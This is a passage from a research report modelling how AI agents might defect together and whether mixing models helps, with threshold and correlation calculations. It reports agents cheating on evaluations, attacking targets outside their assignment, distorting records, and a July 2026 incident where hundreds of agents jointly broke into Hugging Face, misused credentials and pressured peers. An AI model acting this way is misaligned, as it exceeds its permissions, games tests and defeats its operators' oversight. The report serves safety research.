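The standard would have to become stricter as the number of models grew. To keep the chance that at least one model is faulty at 5%, each model's own chance of being faulty must be about 1% with five independent models, 0.5% with ten, and 0.26% with twenty. Rates that low are hard to verify. A test with no failures in 20 runs, the best result in Lynch and colleagues' simulations, is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%.

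GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. But a shared standard might make models more alike. If every developer trained its models to pass the same tests, the models could share whatever faults the tests missed.

### How independent are different models?

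All the totals above would be lower if models tended to be faulty together, and there are signs that they do. All five models cheated in the UK AISI tests that Constantin describes. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, every model except Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks on targets outside its assignment. In situations like these, one model is already enough to supply a seed, so adding another hardly changes the chance that there is a seed.

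Circumstances can make models misbehave together even if their training was unrelated. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open-weight models to fill in records such as tax reports and medical claims from a given set of facts. The models distorted 1.2% of the records on average, but 24.8% when the instructions implied that the organisation preferred a different account of the facts. If ten models each filled in one record independently, the chance of at least one distortion would rise from 11% to 94%. Qi and colleagues conclude that a rate of misbehaviour describes a model under a particular condition, so there is no single p to put into the formula. Agents in one organisation often share a condition because they receive instructions from the same people.

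Researchers have measured correlation much more thoroughly for mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), the study that Gradient Institute cites, covered more than 350 models. In it, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three developers and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

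The *effective number* of models expresses this correlation as the number of independent models that would be worth as much. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences were related. The models' average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. The first five alone were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more models at the same correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6. The best single model got 71.8% of the answers right, and the majority vote got 72.0%. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84% of the time, while the best single model was right 91% of the time.

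The effective number is designed for votes and averages, so it is only a rough guide to the chance that at least one model is faulty. That chance also depends on what the models have in common. The table below compares two cases, both with p averaging 5% and a correlation of 0.39 between any two models. In the first, shared training methods make a whole generation of models somewhat more or less prone to faults, so p varies between generations (following a Beta distribution). In the second, a shared flaw has a 2% chance of making every model faulty, and otherwise faults occur independently.

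| Distinct models | Independent | Shared methods raise or lower p | One flaw that affects every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 28% |
| 20 | 64% | 21% | 47% |

Correlation weakens the argument that every model adds a weak link, but the last two columns can differ by more than a factor of two even though any two models are equally correlated in both. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that correlations between pairs don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same problem 5.2% of the time, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, but it suggests that models share some flaws that pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

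Misbehaviour may be less correlated across models than wrong answers are. Models learn facts from much the same text, but each developer chooses how to train its models to treat their operators, and the models in Lynch and colleagues' simulations behaved very differently from one another. If misbehaviour is less correlated, the true figures are closer to the "Independent" column.

An organisation shouldn't hope for high correlation, however, because it makes all the models more likely to be faulty at once. If ten models are independent and p is 5%, the chance of that is about one in ten trillion. With a correlation of 0.39, the chance is about 0.2% if shared methods raise or lower p, and 2% if one flaw affects every model. A second model that closely resembles the first adds little to the chance of a seed, but it will probably be faulty whenever the first one is.

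## Does total risk rise or fall as the number of models grows?

A faulty model does limited damage unless other models follow it. Total risk therefore depends on both the chance that at least one model defects and the chance that others follow. Adding models raises the first chance but can raise or lower the second.

A simple calculation can combine them. Suppose an organisation runs K distinct models, each on an equal share of its systems, and all copies of a model behave alike. Each model is independently an instigator (with a 5% chance), a follower that joins once enough others have defected, or a hold-out. Every model observes all the others, and disaster means that more than half of the systems defect. The percentages are illustrative, not measurements of real models. Consider three populations:

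- an eager majority, in which 65% of models are followers that join as soon as any model defects;
- an eager minority, in which only 25% are followers of this kind and 70% are hold-outs;
- a cautious majority, in which 65% are followers but they wait until a fifth of all systems have defected.

| Distinct models | Eager majority | Eager minority | Cautious majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
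| 3 | 13% | 7% | 13% |
| 5 | 21% | 7% | 21% |
| 9 | 35% | 6% | 7% |
| 25 | 71% | 2% | 0.7% |

When followers are eager, a disaster needs at least one instigator, and it needs instigators and followers together to make up more than half of the models. Let i, f and h be the chances that a model is an instigator, a follower or a hold-out. The chance of disaster is then

Σ C(K, m) [(i + f)^m − f^m] h^(K − m),

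where the sum runs over every m greater than K/2 and C(K, m) is the number of ways to choose m models out of K. Subtracting f^m removes the cases in which plenty of models would follow but nobody starts. For three models and an eager majority, the chance that at least two are willing to defect is 78.4%. In 65.5% of all cases at least two are willing but none is an instigator, which leaves 12.9%.

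### Why more models help some populations and hurt others

In the eager majority, 70% of models are either instigators or followers. With 25 models, there is a 98% chance that these two types make up more than half of the group, so one instigator is nearly enough to cause a disaster. The chance of having at least one is 72%. Each added model makes defection more likely to start and does almost nothing to stop it from spreading.

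The eager minority has just as many instigators. But only 30% of its models would ever defect, and the chance that they make up more than half the group falls from 22% with three models to 1.7% with 25. The risk rises slightly at first because the chance of having at least one instigator grows faster than the chance of a willing majority shrinks. This small rise depends on using odd numbers of models. The risk is only 3% with two models and 4% with four, because an even split doesn't count as a disaster.

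The risk from the cautious majority is highest with five models, at 21%, because a lone instigator then runs exactly a fifth of the systems, which is enough to bring in every follower. With six models, a lone instigator runs only 17% of the systems, the followers don't join, and the risk drops to 3%. The risk rises to 8% with ten models, where two instigators are enough, and falls to 1.5% with eleven, where three are needed. With 25 models, five are needed, but the average number of instigators is only 1.25. An organisation that moves from one model to five for safety could therefore quadruple its risk, and would have to keep adding models to get the safety it wanted.

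The law of large numbers underlies all three columns. The mix of instigators, followers and hold-outs is a matter of luck when there are few models, but it is almost certain to be close to the average for the population they come from when there are many. Having many models therefore raises the risk of a cascade if the average mix supports one and lowers it if it doesn't. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) uses the same law to prove Condorcet's jury theorem about majority votes.

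In finance, averaging nearly always helps. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates how much capital an organisation would need per AI agent to cover recoverable financial losses at a 99% confidence level. The figure is $2,245 for a lone agent, $153 per agent in a fleet of 256 independent agents, and $782 per agent if all 256 share one base model. These losses add up, so ordinary results from the other agents dilute one agent's bad result, but in a cascade the other agents may copy the bad one.

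Threshold models with a full range of thresholds also show this effect. At Granovetter's critical spread of thresholds, about 2% of people are instigators, so roughly four in five groups of ten have none. Macy and Evtushenko found that when people followed their thresholds strictly, average participation was 8% in groups of ten and 26% in groups of 1,000. Thresholds were no lower on average in the larger groups, but those groups were much more likely to include someone who would start.

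### Fewer instigators or fewer followers?

An organisation with nine models and an eager majority has a 35% risk. Halving the share of instigators from 5% to 2.5%, by turning the other half into hold-outs, would reduce the risk to 19%. Cutting the share of followers from 65% to 25% instead would reduce it to 6%.

The comparison is a little unfair because halving the instigators changes one model in forty, while the cut in followers changes sixteen. Cutting followers to 40% would achieve about as much as halving the instigators. Which takes less work depends on how hard it is to train a model to ignore a defecting peer, compared with training it never to defect unprompted.

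With more models, though, the advantage of having fewer followers grows. At 25 models, halving the instigators lowers the risk only from 71% to 46%, because there are still so many chances for one to appear. Cutting followers to 25% lowers it to 2%. With this many models, how a model behaves after seeing another one defect matters more than whether it defects unprompted.

### What correlation does to the total

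So far we have treated each model as an independent draw, and some evidence supports this. *AM-Bench* (2026) tested ten leading models in 35 scenarios and found average misalignment rates from near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. No two models were vulnerable in the same pattern of situations. But *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that serious misalignment in one developer's model is evidence about every developer's models, because the theoretical causes aren't specific to one way of training.

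A model made by training the same base model again is probably far from an independent sample. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of two models that differed only in the random seed used for training correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. These were mistakes in judging answers, so they are only a rough guide to defection.

If the 25 models are perfectly correlated, so that all are always of the same type, they are in effect one model, and the risk is 5% in every population. Perfect correlation therefore lowers the risk of the eager majority from 71% to 5% and raises that of the cautious one from 0.7% to 5%. The table below shows two intermediate cases for 25 models, using the two kinds of correlation from the weak-link calculation. In both, the average correlation between any two models' chances of being instigators is 0.39,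 and the models that aren't instigators are still independently followers or hold-outs in the same proportions as before.

| How instigators are related | Eager majority | Cautious majority |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 71% | 0.7% |
| A 2% chance of one flaw that makes every model an instigator | 54% | 2% |
| Shared methods raise or lower every model's chance | 22% | 9% |
| All models of the same type | 5% | 5% |

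The cautious majority's risk is highest when the models share methods, higher even than with 25 identical models. A bad generation of models might contain six or seven instigators, which is enough to make the followers defect too. But since instigators make up 5% of models on average, they can reach a fifth of the total at most a quarter of the time, so no amount or kind of correlation can push this population's risk above 25%.

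Torrado (2026), in *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark*, studies machines that work as long as at least k of their n components do. For components with the same distribution of lifetimes, Torrado proves that the effects of correlation on reliability, added up over every k from 1 to n, come to exactly zero, so if correlation makes a machine more reliable at some values of k, it must make it less reliable at others.

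The same sum works for instigators. Among 25 models, the chance of at least one instigator, plus the chance of at least two, and so on up to 25, equals the average number of instigators, which is 1.25 whether the models are independent or identical. Independent models have a 72% chance of producing at least one instigator and a 0.7% chance of producing at least five. For identical models, the chance is 5% for each number from one to 25, because either all of them are instigators or none are. An eager population is therefore safer when the models are alike, since it needs only one instigator, while a cautious population is safer when they are independent, since it needs several at once.

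Real models show this trade-off in their mistakes. Kohli's nine judges were all correct on 290 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been correct on about 29. But Kohli's judges were also all wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected for independent judges. An organisation that a single mistake could ruin should therefore prefer correlated judges like Kohli's, while one that only a unanimous mistake could ruin should prefer independent judges.

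Investors have long priced the correlation between defaults. GlobalCapital's *Pricing Synthetic CDO's* describes contracts that divide the losses on a pool of debts into layers. As defaults become more correlated, insurance gets cheaper on the layer that takes the first losses and more expensive on the senior layer, which loses money only if defaults are widespread.

Correlation caps the effective number of models and also limits how much averaging can reduce variance. For the seven trading models in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, the variance of the group's average behaviour could not fall below about half that of a single model, however many similar models were added.

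### A case in which the number of models makes no difference

Adding models makes some populations safer and others more dangerous. In a borderline case, the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose each model independently has probability p of being an instigator, and each non-instigator has a threshold that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that every model defects is then p, however many models there are.

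With two models this takes a few lines. Both are instigators with probability p², and then both defect. Exactly one is an instigator with probability 2p(1 − p). It makes up half of the models, so the other joins if its threshold is at most one half, which has probability 1/2. The total is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 1/2 = p² + p − p² = p.

For larger numbers, suppose j of the K models are instigators. The thresholds of the others must be low enough and well enough spaced for the cascade to pass every stage, and Fontanari points out that for evenly spread thresholds this is equivalent to a known puzzle about parking. Cars enter a one-way street in turn. Each drives to its preferred space and, if that is taken, parks in the next free one. Kenyon and Yin (2021), in *Parking functions*, count the lists of preferences that let every car park. For m cars and n spaces, there are

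(n − m + 1)(n + 1)^(m − 1).

In terms of this puzzle, each of the K − j models that aren't instigators is a car, and a model with a threshold between (s − 1)/K and s/K prefers space s. The cascade reaches every model exactly when all the cars can park in the first K − 1 spaces. Putting n = K − 1 and m = K − j into the formula gives j × K^(K − j − 1) successful lists out of K^(K − j) possible ones, so the chance that the cascade reaches every model is j/K.

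Kenyon and Yin's proof of the count also shows why the answer is so simple. The proof adds a Kth space and bends the street into a circle, so that a car that reaches the end can continue from the start. All K − j cars then find a space, and j spaces stay empty. Moving every car's preference along by one also moves the empty spaces along by one, so each space is equally likely to be empty. The Kth space is therefore empty with probability j/K, and whenever it is empty, all the cars would have found spaces on the original street.

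If j instigators among K models lead to a complete cascade with probability j/K, the overall chance of a complete cascade is the average share of instigators, p. For a single instigator the formula gives 1/K, which matches *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*. When p is 5%, going from five models to 25 raises the chance of at least one instigator from 23% to 72% but lowers the chance that a cascade, once started, becomes complete from 22% to 7%, so the overall chance stays at 5%.

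Correlation between instigators doesn't change this result, because it leaves their average share at p, but the distribution of thresholds can. If low thresholds are more common than in the even spread, so that F(x) is at least x everywhere, the chance that every model defects is at least p for any number of models. If F(x) is at most x everywhere, that chance is at most p. For example, with two models and p at 5%, the chance is 7% if F(x) is the square root of x and 2.6% if F(x) is x².

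The exact balance also depends on counting only complete cascades. The parking formula leads to the chance that exactly s of the K models defect, for any s from 1 to K:

C(K, s) × p × [p + (1 − p)s/K]^(s − 1) × [(1 − p)(1 − s/K)]^(K − s).

Setting s equal to K gives p again, so an organisation that would be ruined only by losing every system could be indifferent to the number of models. But adding up the chances for every s above K/2 gives 5% for one model, 8% for three, 10% for five, 13% for nine and 21% for 25, so an organisation that would be ruined by losing half of its systems should still prefer fewer models.

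### What the calculation leaves out

Few organisations divide their work equally among models. Suppose one of nine models runs 60% of the systems and the other eight run 5% each. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) measures diversity with the Hill–Shannon index, a formula from biology that converts unequal shares into an equivalent number of equal ones. These nine models count as 4.5. But the index doesn't predict the risk, because only the large model can take the defecting share above one half. Compared with nine equal models, the risk falls from 35% to 27% for the eager majority and from 7% to 5% for the cautious one. For the eager minority it rises from 6% to 13%, because a single follower, if it is the large model, now adds as much to the defecting share as several equal models would.

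The 5% chance also assumes that instigators arise by accident. An attacker who takes over one of nine equal models at random causes a disaster 94% of the time with the eager majority, 33% with the cautious majority and 19% with the eager minority. With only one model, the attacker would always succeed, so diversity reduces this risk, but only slightly if the other models are eager to follow.

An attack may also reach more than one model, since prompts that get past one model's safeguards often work on others, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes. If the attacker took over two of the nine models, the cautious followers would see more than a fifth of all systems defect, and the chance of disaster would rise from 33% to 97%. An attacker might not even need to take over a model. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* fed every trading agent the same false claims that a share was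 overvalued. When AI agents did all the trading, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did in the comparison market.

Partial observation can also remove the protection that caution gives, since one defector is enough for a cautious follower that sees only five systems.

The calculation also leaves out time and human intervention. Operators could switch off the first model to defect, which would help most when followers are cautious, because the cascade then can't spread until more instigators defect.

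## What do experiments with groups of AI systems show?

The last calculation used made-up shares of instigators, followers and hold-outs. Experiments can measure how readily AI systems follow one another, but most study something milder than defection. In some, agents pick up one another's preferences or mistakes. In others, an attacker plants a falsehood and tries to get a group to accept it. Deliberate joint defection, in which agents knowingly act together against the people responsible for them, is harder to set up. The best evidence on it in this report comes from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which was not planned as an experiment.

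### How strongly do AI systems follow one another?

In 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran an experiment called Music Lab, in which people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several parallel online markets. In the markets where people could see how often others had downloaded each song, an early lead could turn a mediocre song into a hit.

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. They replaced the recordings with the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing the others' choices. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations, and in half of these groups the most recommended songs also came first in the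 list. All agents in a group ran on the same model, but each had its own persona with a favourite kind of music.

To measure herding, let p_i be song i's share of the recommendations in a group that saw the counts, and q_i its share among the agents that chose independently. The divergence between the two is

Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i),

summed over all the songs. It is zero if the counts made no difference. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as the people in Music Lab when the list was in random order, and about four times as far when popular songs came first.

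Groups running on the same model under the same conditions also ended up with different hits. The agents' tastes were stable, since two random halves of the independent agents recommended almost the same songs. When popular songs were listed first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for all 13 models. These groups diverged because of who happened to choose first, unlike Granovetter's two crowds, which diverged because of one person's threshold.

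People corrected themselves more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab markets with visible counts, the second half of the choices was closer to the independent ranking than the first half. Some groups of models moved closer and others moved further away, and the average change was near zero when popular songs came first. Hashemi and colleagues don't rule out that the models would have corrected themselves in longer runs. Letting agents read twelve songs instead of four reduced herding, but making the non-reasoning models' word choices less random did not.

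The models differed widely. With popular songs first, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, diverged more than eight times as far. More capable models generally herded less. A model's score on a general capability index correlated with its divergence at −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when the list was in random order. Newer models may therefore herd less on tasks this simple. Hashemi and colleagues expect this, but they warn that harder tasks, conversation and incentives to conform could increase herding.

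The comparison with people is rough, because people listened to music and downloaded it, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. The difference between recommending songs and defecting is much larger, because recommending a popular song breaks no rule. An agent that follows the crowd in this experiment might still refuse to do something its operators have forbidden, even if other agents are doing it.

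Research on tipping points is more relevant to cascades. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli in which populations of language-model agents developed shared conventions, and committed minorities then moved whole populations to different ones. A committed minority is a seed that never changes back, so the experiment supports the idea of a critical seed among AI agents. But the experiment tested only conventions, and a model's critical seed for misconduct may differ from its critical seed for a convention.

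### Falsehoods spread furthest from the centre

Developers often build teams of agents with a framework, software that determines which agent reads whose messages. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counting how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent eventually relied on the notice.

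Some of these teams included agents assigned to review the others' work, and the falsehood still spread. This suggests that giving agents different roles is a poor substitute for using agents that differ in what they will accept.

How far the falsehood spread depended heavily on where it started. Two of the frameworks route all communication through a central agent. When Xie and colleagues planted the falsehood there, it reached every agent in both frameworks, but when they planted it in a worker, it reached only 10% of agents in one and 16% in the other.

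Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found the same pattern when an attacker argued its case. They had groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one agent instructed to defend a wrong answer throughout. Using only questions that the group got right without an attacker, they measured how many of the other agents switched from the right answer to a wrong one by the end. In groups of six, 65% of the other agents switched when the attacker was in the central position, 33% when everyone could talk to everyone, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge.

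That order held for all six models they tested, although some models were much easier to persuade than others. An organisation that mixes models should therefore choose its central model most carefully. Burkholz, a co-author of this study, had earlier found with Schweitzer that giving better-connected members higher thresholds made cascades smaller, which is consistent with this advice.

### Do AI systems have thresholds?

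The threshold rule assumes that a system ignores its peers until enough of them have defected, and then joins completely. Abedini and colleagues describe their agents with a different rule, which Friedkin and Johnsen developed to explain how people form opinions. Each agent has a belief b_i, expressed as a probability for each possible answer, and updates it every round:

b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i)[α_i b_i(t) + (1 − α_i) Σ w_ij b_j(t)].

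Here s_i is the agent's starting belief, γ_i is how strongly it holds on to that belief, α_i is its reluctance to change its current belief, and w_ij is the weight it gives to agent j. The new belief is a weighted average, so agents move gradually towards their neighbours' beliefs and don't wait for a particular number of other agents to move first.

This averaging rule describes the agents well on questions like these. When fitted to the probabilities that agents reported during the discussions, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. When fitted only to the earlier rounds, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

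If agents average, a wider spread is much less dangerous. Let ψ be the weight that an agent's final belief puts on its peers instead of on its own starting belief:

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [1 − (1 − γ)α].

Suppose everyone talks to everyone, there are N agents including one attacker that never gives way, and each of the others gives the attacker a weight w. The attacker's starting belief then makes up this share of the group's final average belief:

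1/N + (N − 1)wψ / (N[1 − ψ(1 − w)]).

This formula assumes that all agents except the attacker have the same ψ. If they differ in ψ but all give the same weights to others, repeating the derivation produces the same formula with the average ψ in place of the common one. Making some agents more suggestible and others less so therefore doesn't change the attacker's overall influence, as long as the average ψ stays the same.

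In a hypothetical group of six, each of the five ordinary agents starts out certain of the right answer and gives the attacker a weight of one fifth. If all five have a ψ of 0.8, each ends up putting a probability of 44% on the attacker's answer, and none switches. If two have a ψ of 0.95 and three have 0.7, the average is still 0.8, but the first two end at 53% and switch, while the other three end at 39%.

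So the wider spread makes two agents switch, but it doesn't start a cascade. The other three have already taken the pair's growing doubts into account by the time the pair change their answers. Under the threshold rule, two switches could have been enough to make a third agent switch.

Defection probably falls somewhere between the averaging rule and the threshold rule. While agents discuss whether to do something, each can respond to the others' partial doubts, and averaging may describe them well. But some acts, such as leaking a password, are all-or-nothing. If systems see only what their peers have done, they can't detect a small change in one system's inclination until it acts, and the threshold rule fits better. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* also reported that agents can keep a position after those who pressed it on them have left. This is hard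 to reconcile with the assumption that agents are always drawn back towards a fixed starting belief.

Xie and colleagues use a third rule, which resembles the spread of a disease. In each round, every agent that relies on the falsehood has a chance β of passing it to each agent that reads its messages. An agent that hasn't yet adopted the falsehood does so with probability

1 − Π(1 − βs_j),

where s_j is the probability that agent j has adopted it and the product runs over the agents it reads. An agent that has adopted the falsehood drops it again at a rate δ. A small error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of links) measures how densely the agents are connected. If n agents all read one another, ρ is n − 1.

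For teams without a central agent, the best fit was a β of 0.37 and a δ of 0.025. With those values, βρ would be 1.48 in a team of five that all read one another, about sixty times δ. Agents often adopt the falsehood after a single exposure and rarely correct themselves. In a large team of this kind, the falsehood's early growth would depend on how easily agents adopt it on average, and differences among them would have almost no effect. Lowering that average, or adding agents that check claims against outside evidence, would have a larger effect.

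### Agents that rarely start trouble may readily join it

None of these experiments required an agent to do anything its operators had forbidden. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that case. It compares collective misbehaviour to an epidemic, in which an agent occasionally misbehaves on its own, others catch the behaviour, and some recover. The agents that misbehave on their own are the instigators, and those that catch the behaviour are the followers.

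Researchers tested whether AI agents would continue unsafe work already in progress, using 20 scenarios in which an agent could use its tools to take a prohibited action. On normal tasks, the four model set-ups took that action in 0% to 5% of cases. The researchers then gave each agent a record of unsafe work, generated with a modified model, and told it to continue. The agents then took the prohibited action in 40% to 95% of cases, depending on the set-up. When asked directly to cause the same harm, they did so less often, by 5 to 45 percentage points.

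These results make the eager majority in the last section, with 5% instigators and 65% followers, look less far-fetched. But the two sets of figures aren't interchangeable, because the earlier ones were shares of models and these are how often one set-up goes wrong across different scenarios. Twenty scenarios are also too few to measure how rarely an agent starts something by itself.

The results allow a rough calculation for mixed groups. Suppose every agent that continues unsafe work passes it to two others. If all recipients behave like the most resistant set-up, each unsafe agent produces an average of 2 × 0.40 = 0.8 more, and the chain dies out. If they all behave like the most susceptible set-up, each produces an average of 1.9 more, and the chain can grow. In a random mixture of the two, the average exceeds 1 when more than 18% of the agents are susceptible.

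A mixed group is therefore safer than one using only the susceptible set-up but more dangerous than one using only the resistant set-up. Mixing helps only if the organisation would otherwise have used the susceptible one. This calculation assumes that every agent passes on work equally often and that one recipient's response doesn't affect another's. Wu and colleagues tested single handovers and state that they haven't demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

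They also examined 14 software set-ups for testing agents, to see whether supposedly separate runs could communicate. They found several possible routes, and in one common set-up they confirmed that information could pass from one run to another. An operator may therefore be wrong to believe that each system has no neighbours, and hence that κ is zero.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity exercises. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually stuck on one of these.

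Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent and didn't intend to release. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The incident is therefore mainly evidence about what copies of a single model do together.

It may also offer weak evidence of a difference between the two models. The investigators obtained records of 1,074 agents on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol that had used the main message board. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the internal model, about 62% of its agents on the board took part, compared with about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The totals are rough, and GPT-5.6 Sol's agents may have run at different times or on different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that Sol had a higher threshold.

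Agents joined the attack quickly once it seemed likely to work. About 20% of the agents on the board were taking part when one of them confirmed, early on July 11, that it had found a way to read files on Hugging Face's systems. By that afternoon the figure was over 90%.

Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wanted to learn how their exercises would be scored, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 were responding to an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers or strengthen the group. An agent could have several motives, and the researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely.

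Most of the agents seem to have joined because they had just learned that the attack was feasible and might help them. This doesn't fit a simple chain in which each agent waits for a certain share of the others to join. In Granovetter's terms, the discovery raised the benefit of joining and so lowered every agent's threshold at once, much as a price cut does in Granovetter and Soong's market. A whole population can join this way even if its members' thresholds are almost identical.

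But the agents did influence one another. They learned of the discovery from the board, divided up the work there, and often wrote in their private reasoning about helping "the collective". According to one researcher, agents had been trained to collaborate in some settings, which might explain part of this. The investigators did not examine that possibility.

About 500 agents on the board never joined the attack. Most of them probably had no opportunity, because the 700 that did join were the vast majority of those using the board at the time. The 533 agents that had been active for at least four hours before the attack took off are more informative, and fewer than one in ten of them did not join.

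The reasons some agents stayed out are only partly known. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using credentials it had no right to, but wouldn't restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts very rarely changed what the agents did.

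A few agents refused to defect, but this had no visible effect on the others. They were too few to keep the share of defectors down, and they could not block defection from spreading because every agent could read all the others' messages.

The attack lost momentum when a large number of agents stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. They included all eleven that the analysis had classified as the attack's most important coordinators. The incident doesn't show whether removing those eleven alone would have been enough, because so many others stopped with them.

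The details also call for caution because the records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and too readily accepting other agents' descriptions of their conduct. The overall numbers are more reliable than the account of any one agent's motives.

### Can copies of one model have different thresholds?

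Copies of a model share their training, but they can differ in how easily others sway them. Abedini and colleagues produced such differences with instructions alone. When they told the ordinary agents to be more stubborn and more persuasive, the attacker usually won over fewer of them. These instructions had little effect on Ministral 3 14B, the smallest of the six models, which had trouble keeping to its assigned character.

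A system's resistance also depends on who is trying to persuade it and how. In one framework that Xie and colleagues tested, a bare false claim ended up in the team's final work in 0% to 3% of runs, but the same kind of claim presented as company policy ended up there in 85% to 97%.

Abedini and colleagues found something similar when they gave every agent a trust score, based on ten warm-up questions, and told the others to rely on it. The scores protected the group if the attacker gave wrong answers from the start. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly before misleading the others was more successful than it would have been without scores. The table shows the share of initially correct agents that the attacker won over.

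| Model | No trust scores | Attacker first earned a high trust score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 95% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most resistant of these models in the first case and the least resistant in the second. Ranking models by their thresholds would therefore be misleading unless the ranking specified whose behaviour they were responding to. When the researchers also updated the scores during the main test, using each agent's initial answers to a random fifth of the questions, the attacker lost much of this advantage, and the figure for GPT-OSS-120B fell to 15%.

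In the July incident, a less controlled setting, some projects on the message board needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own exercise. The organisers looked for agents that had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One agent that gave in had reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another had devised one of these experiments but took its own version apart minutes before finishing because it didn't want to risk its result.

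Nearly all the agents on the board ran on the same model, so most of the differences in their willingness to defect must have come from their circumstances. An agent with nothing left to lose has a lower threshold than a copy that still expects to succeed. If an organisation starts its agents at staggered times, some will always be near the end of their budgets while others have barely begun. This could produce the kind of closely spaced thresholds that let the riot in Granovetter's example spread through the whole crowd.

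A company with a single model could narrow such a spread by changing what its agents know or stand to lose, without replacing the model.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a group of different models with groups that each run on just one of those models. Hashemi and colleagues and Abedini and colleagues both leave mixed populations to later work, and a single model was too dominant in the July incident for it to serve as a test. There is good evidence that models differ in susceptibility, but the effect of combining them in one group still has to be calculated.

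A comparison between single-model and mixed-model groups would be easy to get wrong. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of groups of agents, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) list the mix of models as one of eight conditions that affect how far an attack spreads. They warn that these conditions often change together. A team that adds a second model will often also give it a different job, instructions and permissions, and any of these might explain a change in the result.

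Yang and colleagues also recommend repeating an experiment without the interaction, to find out whether the interaction mattered. For the July incident, this would mean giving agents the same impossible exercises and the same news that a break-in was feasible, but no sign that any other agent was taking part. If most of them attacked anyway, the 700 cases would look less like a cascade and more like separate results of one shared flaw.

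To isolate the effect of spread in resistance, researchers could first measure how often an agent joins in after seeing none, one, two or more of its peers misbehave. They could then use instructions to make some copies of a model more resistant and others less so, and compare groups with the same average resistance but different spreads. They could also keep the spread fixed and vary the number of models in a group. The models in Abedini and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from 9% to 49% under the same attack, already differ enough to make that possible.

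## Do different aims or early warnings cancel the added risk?

Most of the calculations so far count every defection equally towards every other system's threshold, and few allow for a human response. Defenders of diversity can object to both simplifications. Misaligned systems with different aims have little reason to help one another, so a mixed population may contain many more hold-outs than a bell curve suggests. If a mixed population does fail, it may also fail early and on a small scale, while people can still correct the problem.

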